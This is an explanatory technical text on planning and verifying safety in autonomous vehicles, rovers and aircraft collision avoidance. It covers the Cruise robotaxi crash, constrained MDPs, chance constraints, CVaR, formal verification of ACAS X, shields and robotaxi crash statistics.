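On October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour.

Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the accident by the engineering firm Exponent, with most of the description of the planner blacked out. The taxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planner checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether they might hit each other, so it did not plan for a person landing in the taxi's lane.

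A robust MDP cannot correct an omission like this, because its adversary can only change the probabilities of outcomes already in the model. The table for the imaginary rover has no line in which the rover tips over, so the rover would stay upright even under the worst model in any uncertainty set.

After the impact, the taxi's estimate of its current state was also wrong. The woman was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, which could detect only her raised leg. The software classified the crash as a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop and stayed there if it had detected a frontal collision with a person, but instead it pulled over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map marked the edge of the lane wrongly, so it kept searching for a better place to stop.

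Exponent calls the mistaken side impact the root cause of the second movement. It found that losing track of the woman's class made no difference at this stage, because the collision software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The taxi had, however, recorded a pedestrian being hit a few feet away and then lost track of her. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this alone should have stopped it from moving without a remote operator's approval. The two accounts are compatible, since the calculation Exponent blames did not use the evidence Koopman points to.

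A planner that kept a belief could have used this evidence even if it gave a side impact a much higher probability. The left-turn example used penalties of 1 point for each second of waiting and 1,000 for injuring someone. With those penalties, if the planner gives a probability of only 1% to a person being under the car, pulling over has an expected penalty of 10. Cruise's remote operators connected to the car within 5 seconds, so waiting for them would have added a penalty of at most 5. Staying put is better unless the probability is below 0.5%. A planner that treats the side impact as certain assigns no expected injury penalty to pulling over.

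In the end, the taxi stopped because one of its wheels was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and describes a software update that would have kept the taxi where it was. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, the agency closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

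Uber and Cruise each fixed the gap that an accident had exposed. Finding such gaps before an accident is much harder because the events are so rare. Cruise estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that is right, a fleet would have only a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the problem in its first five million miles, roughly the distance Cruise's cars had driven.

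## How can the risk of disaster be limited?

A planner that maximises average reward accepts a small chance of disaster whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose a rover's route offers fifty shortcuts. Each saves a day, worth 1 point, but has a 1% chance of wrecking the rover, a loss of 50 points. The expected loss from each shortcut is about half a point, less than the point gained, so the planner takes all fifty. Over the whole route, the rover then has a 39% chance of being wrecked.

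*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) notes that operators of most space missions want an explicit limit on the probability of failure, which an ordinary MDP can't express. It gives the example of NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers. Before the rovers entered the Martian atmosphere, operators decided whether to correct their course by checking that the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

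### Why a penalty does not set the probability

Suppose the operators of the imaginary rover would accept a loss on 1% of missions. No penalty produces that rate, because the planner switches from the force policy to the gentle policy at a penalty of 22.25 points. A penalty of 22.24 gives a loss on 2.44% of missions, and a penalty of 22.26 gives none. At exactly 22.25 the two policies tie, and the solver may return either.

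If the penalty for a disaster is fixed, the probability of a disaster depends on everything else in the model. Operators who want to hold that probability at a chosen level have to let the penalty vary.

### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP keeps the disaster out of the reward. It has one reward to maximise and one or more separate costs, each with a limit D on its expected total:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ D.

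For the rover, we drop the 50-point penalty, count a wreck as a cost of 1 and set D = 0.01. Without the penalty, the force policy is worth 8.29 points from Base and the gentle policy is still worth 7.75.

The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It takes the dual linear programme of an ordinary MDP, whose unknowns are the expected counts of each action in each state (the state-action frequencies), and adds the limit as one more inequality. If x stands for these counts, the rover's programme is to maximise

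7x(sand) + 7x(rock) − 2x(gentle) − x(force)

subject to

- x(sand) + x(rock) = 1 + 0.5x(gentle) + 0.9x(force)
- x(gentle) + x(force) = 0.2x(sand) + 0.5x(gentle)
- 0.1x(force) ≤ 0.01,

with no negative numbers. The first two lines are the usual balance for Base and Stuck, and the third is the limit on losses. The solution is 1.2375 sand crossings, 0.295 gentle attempts and 0.1 uses of force, worth 7.97 points.

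The planner calculates the policy by dividing each frequency by the total for its state, a rule given in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025). A Stuck rover should use force with probability 0.1/0.395 = 0.25 at each attempt. Alternatively, the operators could choose a policy at random once before each launch, with probability 0.41 for the force policy and 0.59 for the gentle policy. This gives the same loss probability of 0.41 × 2.44% = 1% and the same value of 0.41 × 8.29 + 0.59 × 7.75 = 7.97.

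*Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of course notes, explains why a limit can make the best policy choose actions at random. Without a limit, an optimal solution lies at a corner of the set of possible frequencies, and every corner corresponds to a policy with one action in each state. The limit cuts through this set and creates new corners between the old ones. A policy at a new corner has to choose randomly between actions in some state, and further limits can require more random choices.

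The programme also has a multiplier, which measures how much reward the planner would gain per unit if the operators relaxed the limit. Here the multiplier is (8.29 − 7.75)/0.0244 = 22.25, which equals the penalty threshold because force and gentle score equally at that penalty. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, shows that using the multiplier as a penalty and solving an ordinary MDP fails whenever the best policy has to randomise. The right mixture is then only one of infinitely many policies that tie, and most of the others exceed the limit or take less risk than it allows.

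Learning algorithms often adjust the multiplier as they go, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. In the blog post's small simulation, this worked when the multiplier changed faster than the policy. When it changed more slowly, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use this swinging in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They add the multiplier to the state and keep updating it during operation, so the vehicle alternates between behaviours in a way that provably samples actions from the optimal policy.

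### Is it acceptable to toss a coin?

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls randomising "too hard to sell" in many applications, including self-driving cars. Engineers can reproduce a random choice by recording how the computer generated it, but they would still have to justify it after an accident.

The counterargument is that the operators had already accepted a 1% risk, and the random number only decided which missions would bear it. Forbidding randomness also loses the rover 0.22 points, since the best fixed choice within the limit is the gentle policy. In other problems, the same post shows, the loss can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst. Even deciding whether any policy without randomness satisfies the limits is NP-hard.

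A rover with a memory can avoid both the coin toss and the loss. The first time it gets stuck, it tries the gentle manoeuvre once and uses force if that fails. Every later time, it uses only the gentle manoeuvre. Its probability of being wrecked is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, and its value is again 7.97. The outcome of the first gentle attempt replaces the coin toss. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers, but this policy would be much easier to justify because the rover tries the safe method first.

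Adding memory to the state also fixes some of the problems with penalties. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) records the cost so far in the state and penalises the planner for exceeding the limit. It proves that suitable penalties can then represent limits on the average cost, the probability of exceeding a given cost, or the cost in the worst cases.

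### Limiting the probability of any failure

The rover can be lost only once, so its expected number of losses equals its probability of loss. For failures that can recur, such as driving too close to a cliff, the two differ. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of even one failure over the whole plan:

P(the state is safe at every step) ≥ 1 − Δ,

where Δ is the largest risk the operators accept. The word "joint" matters because small risks accumulate. A car that makes ten decisions a second, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a collision, has a 3.5% chance of a collision within an hour.

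Bellman's equation adds up costs step by step, but the probability of at least one failure isn't a sum of this kind. Ono and colleagues replace it with one that is:

1. They count 1 for every step at which the vehicle is in a forbidden state. By Boole's inequality, the expected count is at least as large as the probability of any failure, so keeping the count below Δ also keeps the probability below Δ.
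2. They choose a penalty λ for each count and solve the resulting ordinary MDP by working backwards from the last step.
3. They work backwards a second time to compute the expected count under that policy.
4. If the count is above Δ they raise λ, and if it is below they lower it. A standard root-finding method narrows the range, usually within 10 to 30 rounds.
5. They stop when the range is small enough and keep the policy from its upper end, which satisfies the limit.

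Limiting the expected number of failures instead of the probability of at least one makes the plan slightly too cautious. Two steps with independent 1% risks have 0.02 expected failures, but the probability of at least one failure is 0.0199. On a simulated map with obstacles, plans with risk limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1% failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of 10,000 runs, so they used most of the risk they were allowed.

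A larger loss can come from the last step, because the method never mixes policies. For the imaginary rover with a 1% limit, it would return the gentle policy, which has no risk but scores 0.22 points less than the mixture. Ono and colleagues prove that this kind of loss stays within a bound the planner can compute for each plan.

### Landing on Mars

Ono and colleagues tested the method on a simulated landing in East Margaritifer, a region of Mars, using terrain data from an orbiting camera. The state is the point where the spacecraft would land without further steering. At three stages of the descent, the planner can move this point by up to 3,000 metres, then 20, then 6. Each correction has a random error, with three standard deviations of 500, 10 and 2 metres at the respective stages. The map covers 2 by 2 kilometres in one-metre squares, which makes four million states at each time step.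 Steep slopes and rocks are forbidden, and the cost is the distance the rover must drive after landing to visit a given number of scientific targets.

| Risk limit | Risk of the plan | Expected drive | Penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 m | 725 |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m | 801 |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m | 911 |

Making the risk limit a hundred times stricter adds less than 8 metres to the average drive, which most mission managers would accept. The last column shows that it would have been hard to meet this limit by guessing a penalty, because raising λ by about a quarter reduces the risk roughly a hundredfold.

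The middle row shows the same kind of jump as the imaginary rover example. When the penalty λ rises past about 800, the best aiming point moves to a different scientific target with fewer obstacles around it, and the risk drops sharply. No value of λ gives a risk close to 0.1%, so the planner uses a plan with a risk of 0.016%.

In 40 runs with random targets and a 0.1% risk limit, planning took about three minutes on average on an ordinary computer of the time. The policy is a table, so a spacecraft would only have to look up its next correction. A similar simulation of a Moon landing, with a 10% risk limit, also let the planner choose the flight path. Allowing 100 days for the journey instead of 10 let the spacecraft descend more steeply and land more precisely, which shortened the expected drive from 676.5 to 648.5 metres.

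The guarantee depends on knowing how large the steering errors are. In *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach to the Architectural Analysis*, Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram lacked this information for the two later stages, which relied on new technology. They therefore used probabilities for the first stage and assumed the worst possible error within fixed bounds for the other two.

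### Faults in the dark

Some craters near the Moon's south pole never receive sunlight. A solar-powered rover can explore them only on its battery, so a breakdown that would be harmless in the sun may leave it without power. *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2024) models a rover that has one random fault every 5 kilometres on average, and each fault stops it for 10 hours. The rover is meant to visit up to five sites in order and then reach a safe place with enough charge.

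The planner first computes a recovery policy, which gives the action most likely to bring the rover to safety from any state. It then looks for a fast route through the sites. To calculate the route's risk, it assumes that the rover follows the recovery policy after its first fault, which avoids planning for every possible sequence of faults. If no route to all the sites meets the risk limit, the planner drops the last site and tries again.

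On maps of Cabeus Crater, a route planned without considering faults had a risk of failure that reached 23% near the first site. A route planned with a 2% limit on that risk had a maximum of 1.7%, but it was half a kilometre longer and took 55.9 hours instead of 53.4.

The table compares the planner with Ono and colleagues' method over 10,000 simulated missions:

| Planner | Average score (1 point per site) | Missions lost | Time to first plan |
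|---|---|---|---|
| Ono and colleagues | 2.79 | 0.8% | 2 hours |
| Lamarre and colleagues | 2.77 | 1.5% | 30 minutes |

The newer method is faster because it mostly uses a model that doesn't record which sites the rover has visited, and so has 1.2 million states instead of 6.9 million. The added speed doesn't produce more science, since the older method visited as many sites with about half the losses. Both results assume a constant fault rate and a fixed repair time, assumptions that Lamarre and colleagues would like to relax. A rover can also still fail under a risk limit. In a longer simulation with a 5% limit, one rover reached safety despite six faults, while another with six faults did not.

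Later studies apply similar ideas to engine and actuator failures. *Low-thrust Interplanetary Trajectories with Missed Thrust Events* (2025) treats the time and length of an engine failure as random and requires the spacecraft to reach its target with a chosen probability. It does this by changing the path before any failure occurs. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) likewise picks paths that let a robot continue if an actuator fails.

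*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) uses a foundation model as the planner and distinguishes reversible actions from irreversible ones. In one run, a robot was replacing a failed battery module when a unit overheated. The plan changed within a tenth of a second of the temperature reading. The robot didn't have to ask Earth for permission because the system doesn't require it for reversible actions, such as closing a shutter.

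### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure without accounting for how bad the failure is. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging the results in the worst fraction α of cases. Operators choose α, for example 20% to average over the worst fifth of missions.

The rover's original scores, with the 50-point penalty, make an easy example. A rover that takes the sand gets stuck at least once on 20% of missions, and these are its worst 20%:

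| Policy | Average of all missions | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| sand, gentle | 7.75 | −1 + 3.75 = 2.75 |
| sand, force | 7.07 | −1 + 0.37 = −0.63 |
| rock | 7 | 7 |

An operator who judges policies by the worst 20% of outcomes should choose the rock. The sand is better only if α is above 62.5%. When α is 100%, the measure is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst case.

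For a random cost Z, the general formula is

CVaR(Z) = minₛ { s + E[max(Z − s, 0)]/α },

where the best s is the cost at which the worst fraction α begins. Lamarre and Kelly (2025), in *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs*, use it to plan a simulated drive through Jezero Crater on Mars. Four stretches of the map are uncertain. The rover covers 150 metres a day on ground it can handle alone, but only 20 if people have to guide it. The table gives the length of the journey in Martian days:

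| Policy optimised for | All cases | Worst 30% | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all cases | 27.38 | 33.60 | 38.04 | 51.37 |
| worst 30% | 27.74 | 32.74 | 36.30 | 44.61 |
| worst 20% | 28.03 | 32.84 | 36.28 | 40.64 |
| worst 10% | 38.75 | 38.75 | 38.75 | 38.75 |

Optimising for the worst 20% adds less than a day to the average journey and takes almost 11 days off the worst tenth. The last step, a policy that takes the long, certain route from the start, is hard to justify because it adds another 11 days on average and saves only 2 in the worst tenth.

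The policy for the worst 30% begins with a short detour to inspect ground similar to that on the direct route. Inspecting this ground helps because it provides evidence about the direct route.

### Planners that abandon their own plans

Under the 1% plan, the imaginary rover uses force on a quarter of its attempts to get free. If it does get stuck and its computer plans again from there with the same 1% limit, the new plan uses force on only 4% of attempts. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls a planner time-consistent if its later choices match those in its original plan, so the rover's planner is not time-consistent.

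This happens because the original plan gives a Stuck rover a 5% chance of being wrecked. That was acceptable at Base because the rover had an 80% chance of never getting stuck. Once it is Stuck, those safe outcomes are no longer possible, and 5% is well over the limit.

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, discuss a starker case from Haviv. A gambler has a 10% chance of winning a lottery and wants to keep the probability of bankruptcy below 30%. Squandering the prize leads to certain bankruptcy, while saving after a loss leaves a 20% risk. The gambler plans to squander after a win and save after a loss, which keeps the total risk within the limit at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. After winning, however, the gambler saves instead, because certain bankruptcy would break the 30% limit.

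After every fault, the lunar rover looks for a new route with a fresh 2% risk limit. In principle this can push the total risk above 2%, because a rover that could have retreated with almost no risk may accept a new 2% risk to visit another site. In the simulations, the total risk stayed at 1.5%.

Using CVaR can also lead to the opposite mistake, where a planner rejects a plan today that would be acceptable tomorrow whatever happened. Suppose a rover must not be late on average in the worst half of cases. Tomorrow it will find either smooth or rough ground, with equal probability. On smooth ground it will arrive exactly on time. On rough ground it has a one-in-four chance of arriving 10 days late, and otherwise arrives 10 days early. The worst half of the rough-ground cases is split evenly between late and early arrivals, so the average delay is zero and the plan passes on either kind of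 ground. Judged today, though, the worst half of all cases contains the late arrivals (an eighth of all cases) and some of the on-time arrivals (three-eighths). These average 2.5 days late, so the plan fails.

This inconsistency is counterintuitive, and it also complicates computation. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) points out that it prevents a planner from dividing the problem into stages and solving them from last to first. Lamarre and Kelly avoid this difficulty by including the cost so far in the state.

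When the limit is on expected cost, the remedy is to carry the unused allowance forward. Chow and Pavone add this "risk-to-go" to the state. The rover starts with 1%, which becomes 0% if it reaches the Goal and 5% if it gets stuck. Replanning from Stuck with a 5% allowance gives the original policy. However, the operators have to accept that the rover will sometimes follow a plan with a known risk five times the limit they first approved.

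Another remedy is to apply CVaR again at every step. This is time-consistent, but *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) warns that the caution compounds from step to step. If each step has two equally likely outcomes and the planner always assumes the worse one, after ten steps it is planning for a sequence of outcomes with a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. Lamarre and Kelly add that the result no longer has a simple meaning that operators could use to choose α.

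### What each limit promises

Suppose a car drifts out of its lane for 1,000 seconds on one trip in 1,000 and never on the others. Three limits that sound similar treat it differently:

| Limit | Result for this car | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 second per trip on average | 1 second | passes |
| At most 0.1% of trips with more than 10 seconds | 0.1% | passes |
| At most 10 seconds on average in the worst 1% of trips | 100 seconds | fails |

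A limit on the average lets many good trips make up for a terrible one. This is reasonable for wear or energy use, but much harder to defend for injuries. A chance constraint ignores how severe a failure is, so it suits a mission that either succeeds or fails, such as a landing. CVaR accounts for severity, but it requires designers to put delays, damage and deaths on a common scale, which a chance constraint does not.

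The operators also have to decide whether a limit applies to each mission or to a whole programme. If 100 independent missions each have a 1% chance of losing their spacecraft, the programme has a 63% chance of losing at least one.

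## How can a planner be shown to be safe?

A planner can meet a 1% risk limit in its own model and still exceed it on a real road. Calculations and proofs can cover every situation in a model, including those too rare to appear in any test, but they depend on the model being right. Tests and crash records are closer to real traffic but cover only what happened during the period recorded.

### Computing the probability of failure

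Probabilistic model checking takes an MDP and a precisely worded property, and computes the probability that the property holds. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, describe the usual language for such properties, temporal logic. It adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic: F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). For the imaginary rover,

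P=?[ F Lost ]

stands for the probability that the rover is ever lost. Suppose it always takes the sand and always uses force when Stuck. If x is the probability of loss from Base and y the probability from Stuck, then x = 0.2y and y = 0.1 + 0.9x, so x = 0.0244.

The checker can also compute the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies, which here are 2.44% and 0. The highest is useful when engineers don't trust the planner, because if the worst policy stays under the limit, no planner can exceed it, at least in the model. The computation is mostly value iteration, so it also suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

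*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014), a NASA study, applied the method to an early version of ACAS X. The model covers the last 40 seconds before two aircraft are horizontally close. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.069%. The highest probability was about 30,000 times lower when counting only the cases in which the pilot immediately follows every advisory.

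Nearly all the risk in the model therefore comes from pilots who respond slowly, yet the model's pilots follow advisories far more often than real pilots obey TCAS. Each second, they have a one-in-six chance of starting to follow a first advisory, so 97% respond within 20 seconds.

The calculation also replaces continuous heights and speeds with a grid. On the standard grid, the height levels are 100 feet apart, the same as the separation that defines a near collision. The computed risk was lower on finer grids, which suggests but doesn't prove that the standard grid overestimates the risk.

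Model checking can expose behaviour that an MDP's penalties fail to discourage. ACAS X's MDP penalises switching directly from a climb advisory to a descent advisory, but the penalty doesn't apply if the first advisory ends shortly before the second begins. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found an encounter in which this happens even with a pilot who always reacts immediately. They also found states in which the system gives no advisory although a near collision is more than 10% likely, but the probability of reaching one was at most 0.3%.

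### Proofs about ACAS X

A formal proof does not require the grid. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) modelled an encounter as a hybrid system, in which the aircraft move continuously under differential equations while the advisories change at separate moments. For each advisory they derived a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near collision.

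Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height, and the pilot responds at once to an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, accelerating at a quarter of g. The aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder needs longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally.

The team used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that no near collision can occur if every advisory comes from its safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this theorem to show how engineers can rewrite the formula for a safe region and carry the proof over to the new formula.

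The theorem is about safe regions, so the team still had to compare them with the real table's advice, which they did at all 649 billion grid points. Assuming pilots take 3 seconds to respond, they found 15 billion points, or 2.3%, where the table's advisory was not provably safe and a better one existed. The other 97.7% include points where no advisory could guarantee safety, so not all of them are safe.

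Many of the 15 billion may be harmless, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct it later. But some exposed real faults. In one case, two aircraft would have crossed safely if a "Do Not Climb" advisory had not levelled one of them off in the other's path. The cause was a poor estimate of the horizontal timing, which the developers then set out to improve.

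The comparison also left out the space between grid points, where ACAS X uses a weighted average of the costs at neighbouring points. Suppose a climb costs 0 at one point and 10 at the next, a descent costs 10 at the first and 0 at the second, and levelling off costs 4 at both. Halfway between them, the costs are 5, 5 and 4, so the system advises levelling off. Checking only the two points would not reveal this, because levelling off is not the best choice at either.

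The proof assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the second assumption by treating the encounter as a game against an intruder that makes its own decisions. It proves that, under stated conditions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, whatever the intruder does within fixed limits on its acceleration. The limits are necessary because no pilot can be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft. The theorem does not guarantee that the ACAS X table will recommend the safe manoeuvre.

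### Checking a compressed table

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, has a horizontal table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes, but then had to show that the networks give safe advice.

Each network has 300 units, each of which outputs the larger of zero and its input. If we knew which units output zero, the network would be a linear function and easy to check, but there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) presents an algorithm that extends the simplex method to such units and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. It often had to do this for only about a tenth of the units.

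The test covered ten properties. One required a network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. For each property, the algorithm searches for an input that breaks it. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including those between grid points. Six properties held on every network tested. Another held on 41 of 45 networks, and the algorithm gave no answer for the other four. Two failed on at least one network, though the researchers later judged one of these failures acceptable. The algorithm ran out of time on the tenth. It used rounded arithmetic, so its findings that a property held were not strictly guaranteed. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which commonly process images. To apply it to a camera, however, engineers would first have to write a formula that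 defines which images contain a pedestrian.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compress the tables without approximation. A binary decision diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the digits that encode a state, in which identical branches merge. Merging saves a lot of space because large regions of the table have the same advisory. Each of the five tables shrinks from 944 megabytes to less than 3, and the diagram gives the same advisory as the original table at every grid point.

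The networks match the tables much less closely. Boniol and colleagues tested five networks and found that they agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the states with no advisory, but in only 57% to 70% of those where the advisory is to turn. A network can therefore have high average accuracy and still make many errors in the most important states, where the aircraft needs to turn.

With a decision diagram, a computer can check a property by testing whether any state meets its conditions but has the wrong advisory. Four of the ten *Reluplex* properties failed on at least one table. Boniol and colleagues conclude that properties proved for the networks can be false for the original tables, but the four failures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. One of the properties had already failed on most of the networks tested, *Reluplex* ran out of time checking another, and it tested a third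 on only one network. The fourth concerns an advisory's score, which the diagrams don't store, so the two checks can't have been identical.

The diagrams also can't handle several intruders, because they leave out the scores that ACAS X has to compare across intruders. When the table fails to satisfy a property, engineers still have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

### Shields

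A shield works during operation. It checks each action the planner proposes and replaces it if it is too dangerous. Engineers can compute a shield from an MDP by ignoring the rewards and finding the lowest achievable probability of disaster after each action:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × minₐ′ risk(s′, a′),

where the risk is 1 once the disaster has happened and 0 once the task has ended safely. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a chosen limit.

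When the rover is Stuck, the risk of losing it is 10% for force and 0% for gentle. If the designers set the penalty for losing the rover at only 20 points, the planner would choose force. A shield with a 5% risk limit would replace force with gentle, despite the faulty reward.

A shield also has to account for risks beyond the next state. Suppose the gentle manoeuvre has stopped working, so a Stuck rover can only use force. Crossing the sand can't wreck the rover directly, but it now carries a 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 risk of wrecking it later. A shield with a 1% limit therefore blocks the sand at Base, where the rover can still take the rock, because no safer action is available once the rover is Stuck.

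A limit on the risk of each decision does not limit the risk of the whole mission. On the route with fifty shortcuts, a shield with a 2% limit would allow all of them.

The main criticism is that a shield inherits the errors of its model. If the model puts the chance that force wrecks the rover at 2% when it is really 10%, a shield with a 5% limit will allow force. The Cruise taxi's software did not register that a person was under the car, so a shield using the same state would have allowed the car to pull over. Jeannin and colleagues proposed checking ACAS X's advice against their safe regions in flight and replacing it where necessary. They noted that this design's strong guarantees hold only when the hybrid model's assumptions are met, and an intruder that turns would violate those assumptions.

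Defenders of shields can reply that a shield's model needs only the variables that affect safety. It can be smaller and more pessimistic than the planner's model, which makes it easier to check. But a very pessimistic shield may block so many actions that the vehicle hardly moves.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Cars can also use fixed rules as a shield. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the Israeli company Mobileye proposed responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which turns ideas such as "keep a safe distance" into formulas. The minimum gap behind another car is

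d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and w that of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at b or more. The car in front brakes at no more than B.

If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum safe gap is about 40 metres. If the actual gap is shorter, the rear car must brake. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility.

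RSS is meant to stop a car from causing a collision. Its designers argued that there would be no crashes if everyone followed the rules, but a driver who runs a red light can still hit a car that obeys them. The guarantee also depends on the values assumed for quantities such as braking. If worn tyres reduce the car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 59 metres, so the 40-metre gap is too short. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that such models should include, but leaves users to choose the values.

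### Searching for rare failures

Simulation can include details that a proof leaves out, but ordinary random sampling rarely produces a disaster. Katz and colleagues point out that if a near mid-air collision has a probability of one in a billion, testers have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate that probability.

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of a run x in the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered sampling, the estimate is

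(1/N) Σ p(x)/q(x),

where N is the number of runs and the sum includes only the runs that fail. Suppose a car crashes whenever a certain event occurs, and the event has a probability of one in a million per trip. If testers make it occur in one trip in ten, 10,000 trips will produce about 1,000 crashes, each with a weight of 1/100,000. The estimate is again one in a million, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion trips for the same precision.

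The estimate is accurate only if p is accurate. If p assumes the event happens once in a million trips but it really happens once in 100,000, the result is ten times too low, however many runs the testers add. The choice of simulated encounters also affects the result. In FAA results that Lee and colleagues reproduce, ACAS Xa lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, depending on the set of encounters.

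Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to fail and treats the search itself as an MDP. The state is that of the simulator, and the actions are disturbances, such as a pilot's unexpected climb. Lee and colleagues use three rewards:

- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a near collision
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

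Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best path is the most probable one that ends in failure. Three disturbances, each with probability 0.1, have a joint probability of 0.001, so the search ranks them above a single disturbance with probability 0.0001.

The method doesn't need access to the system's internals. Monte Carlo tree search chooses the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, and repeating the same seeds reproduces the failure. On an ACAS X prototype, it found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. These are not failure rates, because the search chose the disturbances. In some three-aircraft cases, all the aircraft received the same target climb rate, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew that coordinating aircraft in pairs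 could cause this. The search found no near collisions in the remaining encounters, but it may have missed some.

### How many miles are enough?

If a fleet's failures are independent and average r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−rn). This probability falls to about 5% when rn = 3, so after n miles without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

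Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this calculation to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A single death during the test would raise this to about 435 million. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but companies keep changing their software and expanding to new cities.

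Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the rate for human drivers in the RAND calculation, about three people would have died over that distance, which is too few for a firm comparison. Researchers therefore mostly compare less serious crashes, which are more common.

### The robotaxi crash record

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is the most recent independent comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive.

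Crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers were hard to compare because robotaxi companies have to report even minor contacts, while people often don't report them. The researchers therefore judged which robotaxi crashes a person would typically report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 22% of 736 crashes met this standard, including 64 with a driverless Waymo over about 50 million miles.

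The estimated reduction is based on only 64 crashes, so its 95% range from chance alone is about 60% to 76%. The researchers' judgement adds uncertainty that this range doesn't include. But even if they had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, Waymo's crash rate would still have been 37% lower than human drivers'.

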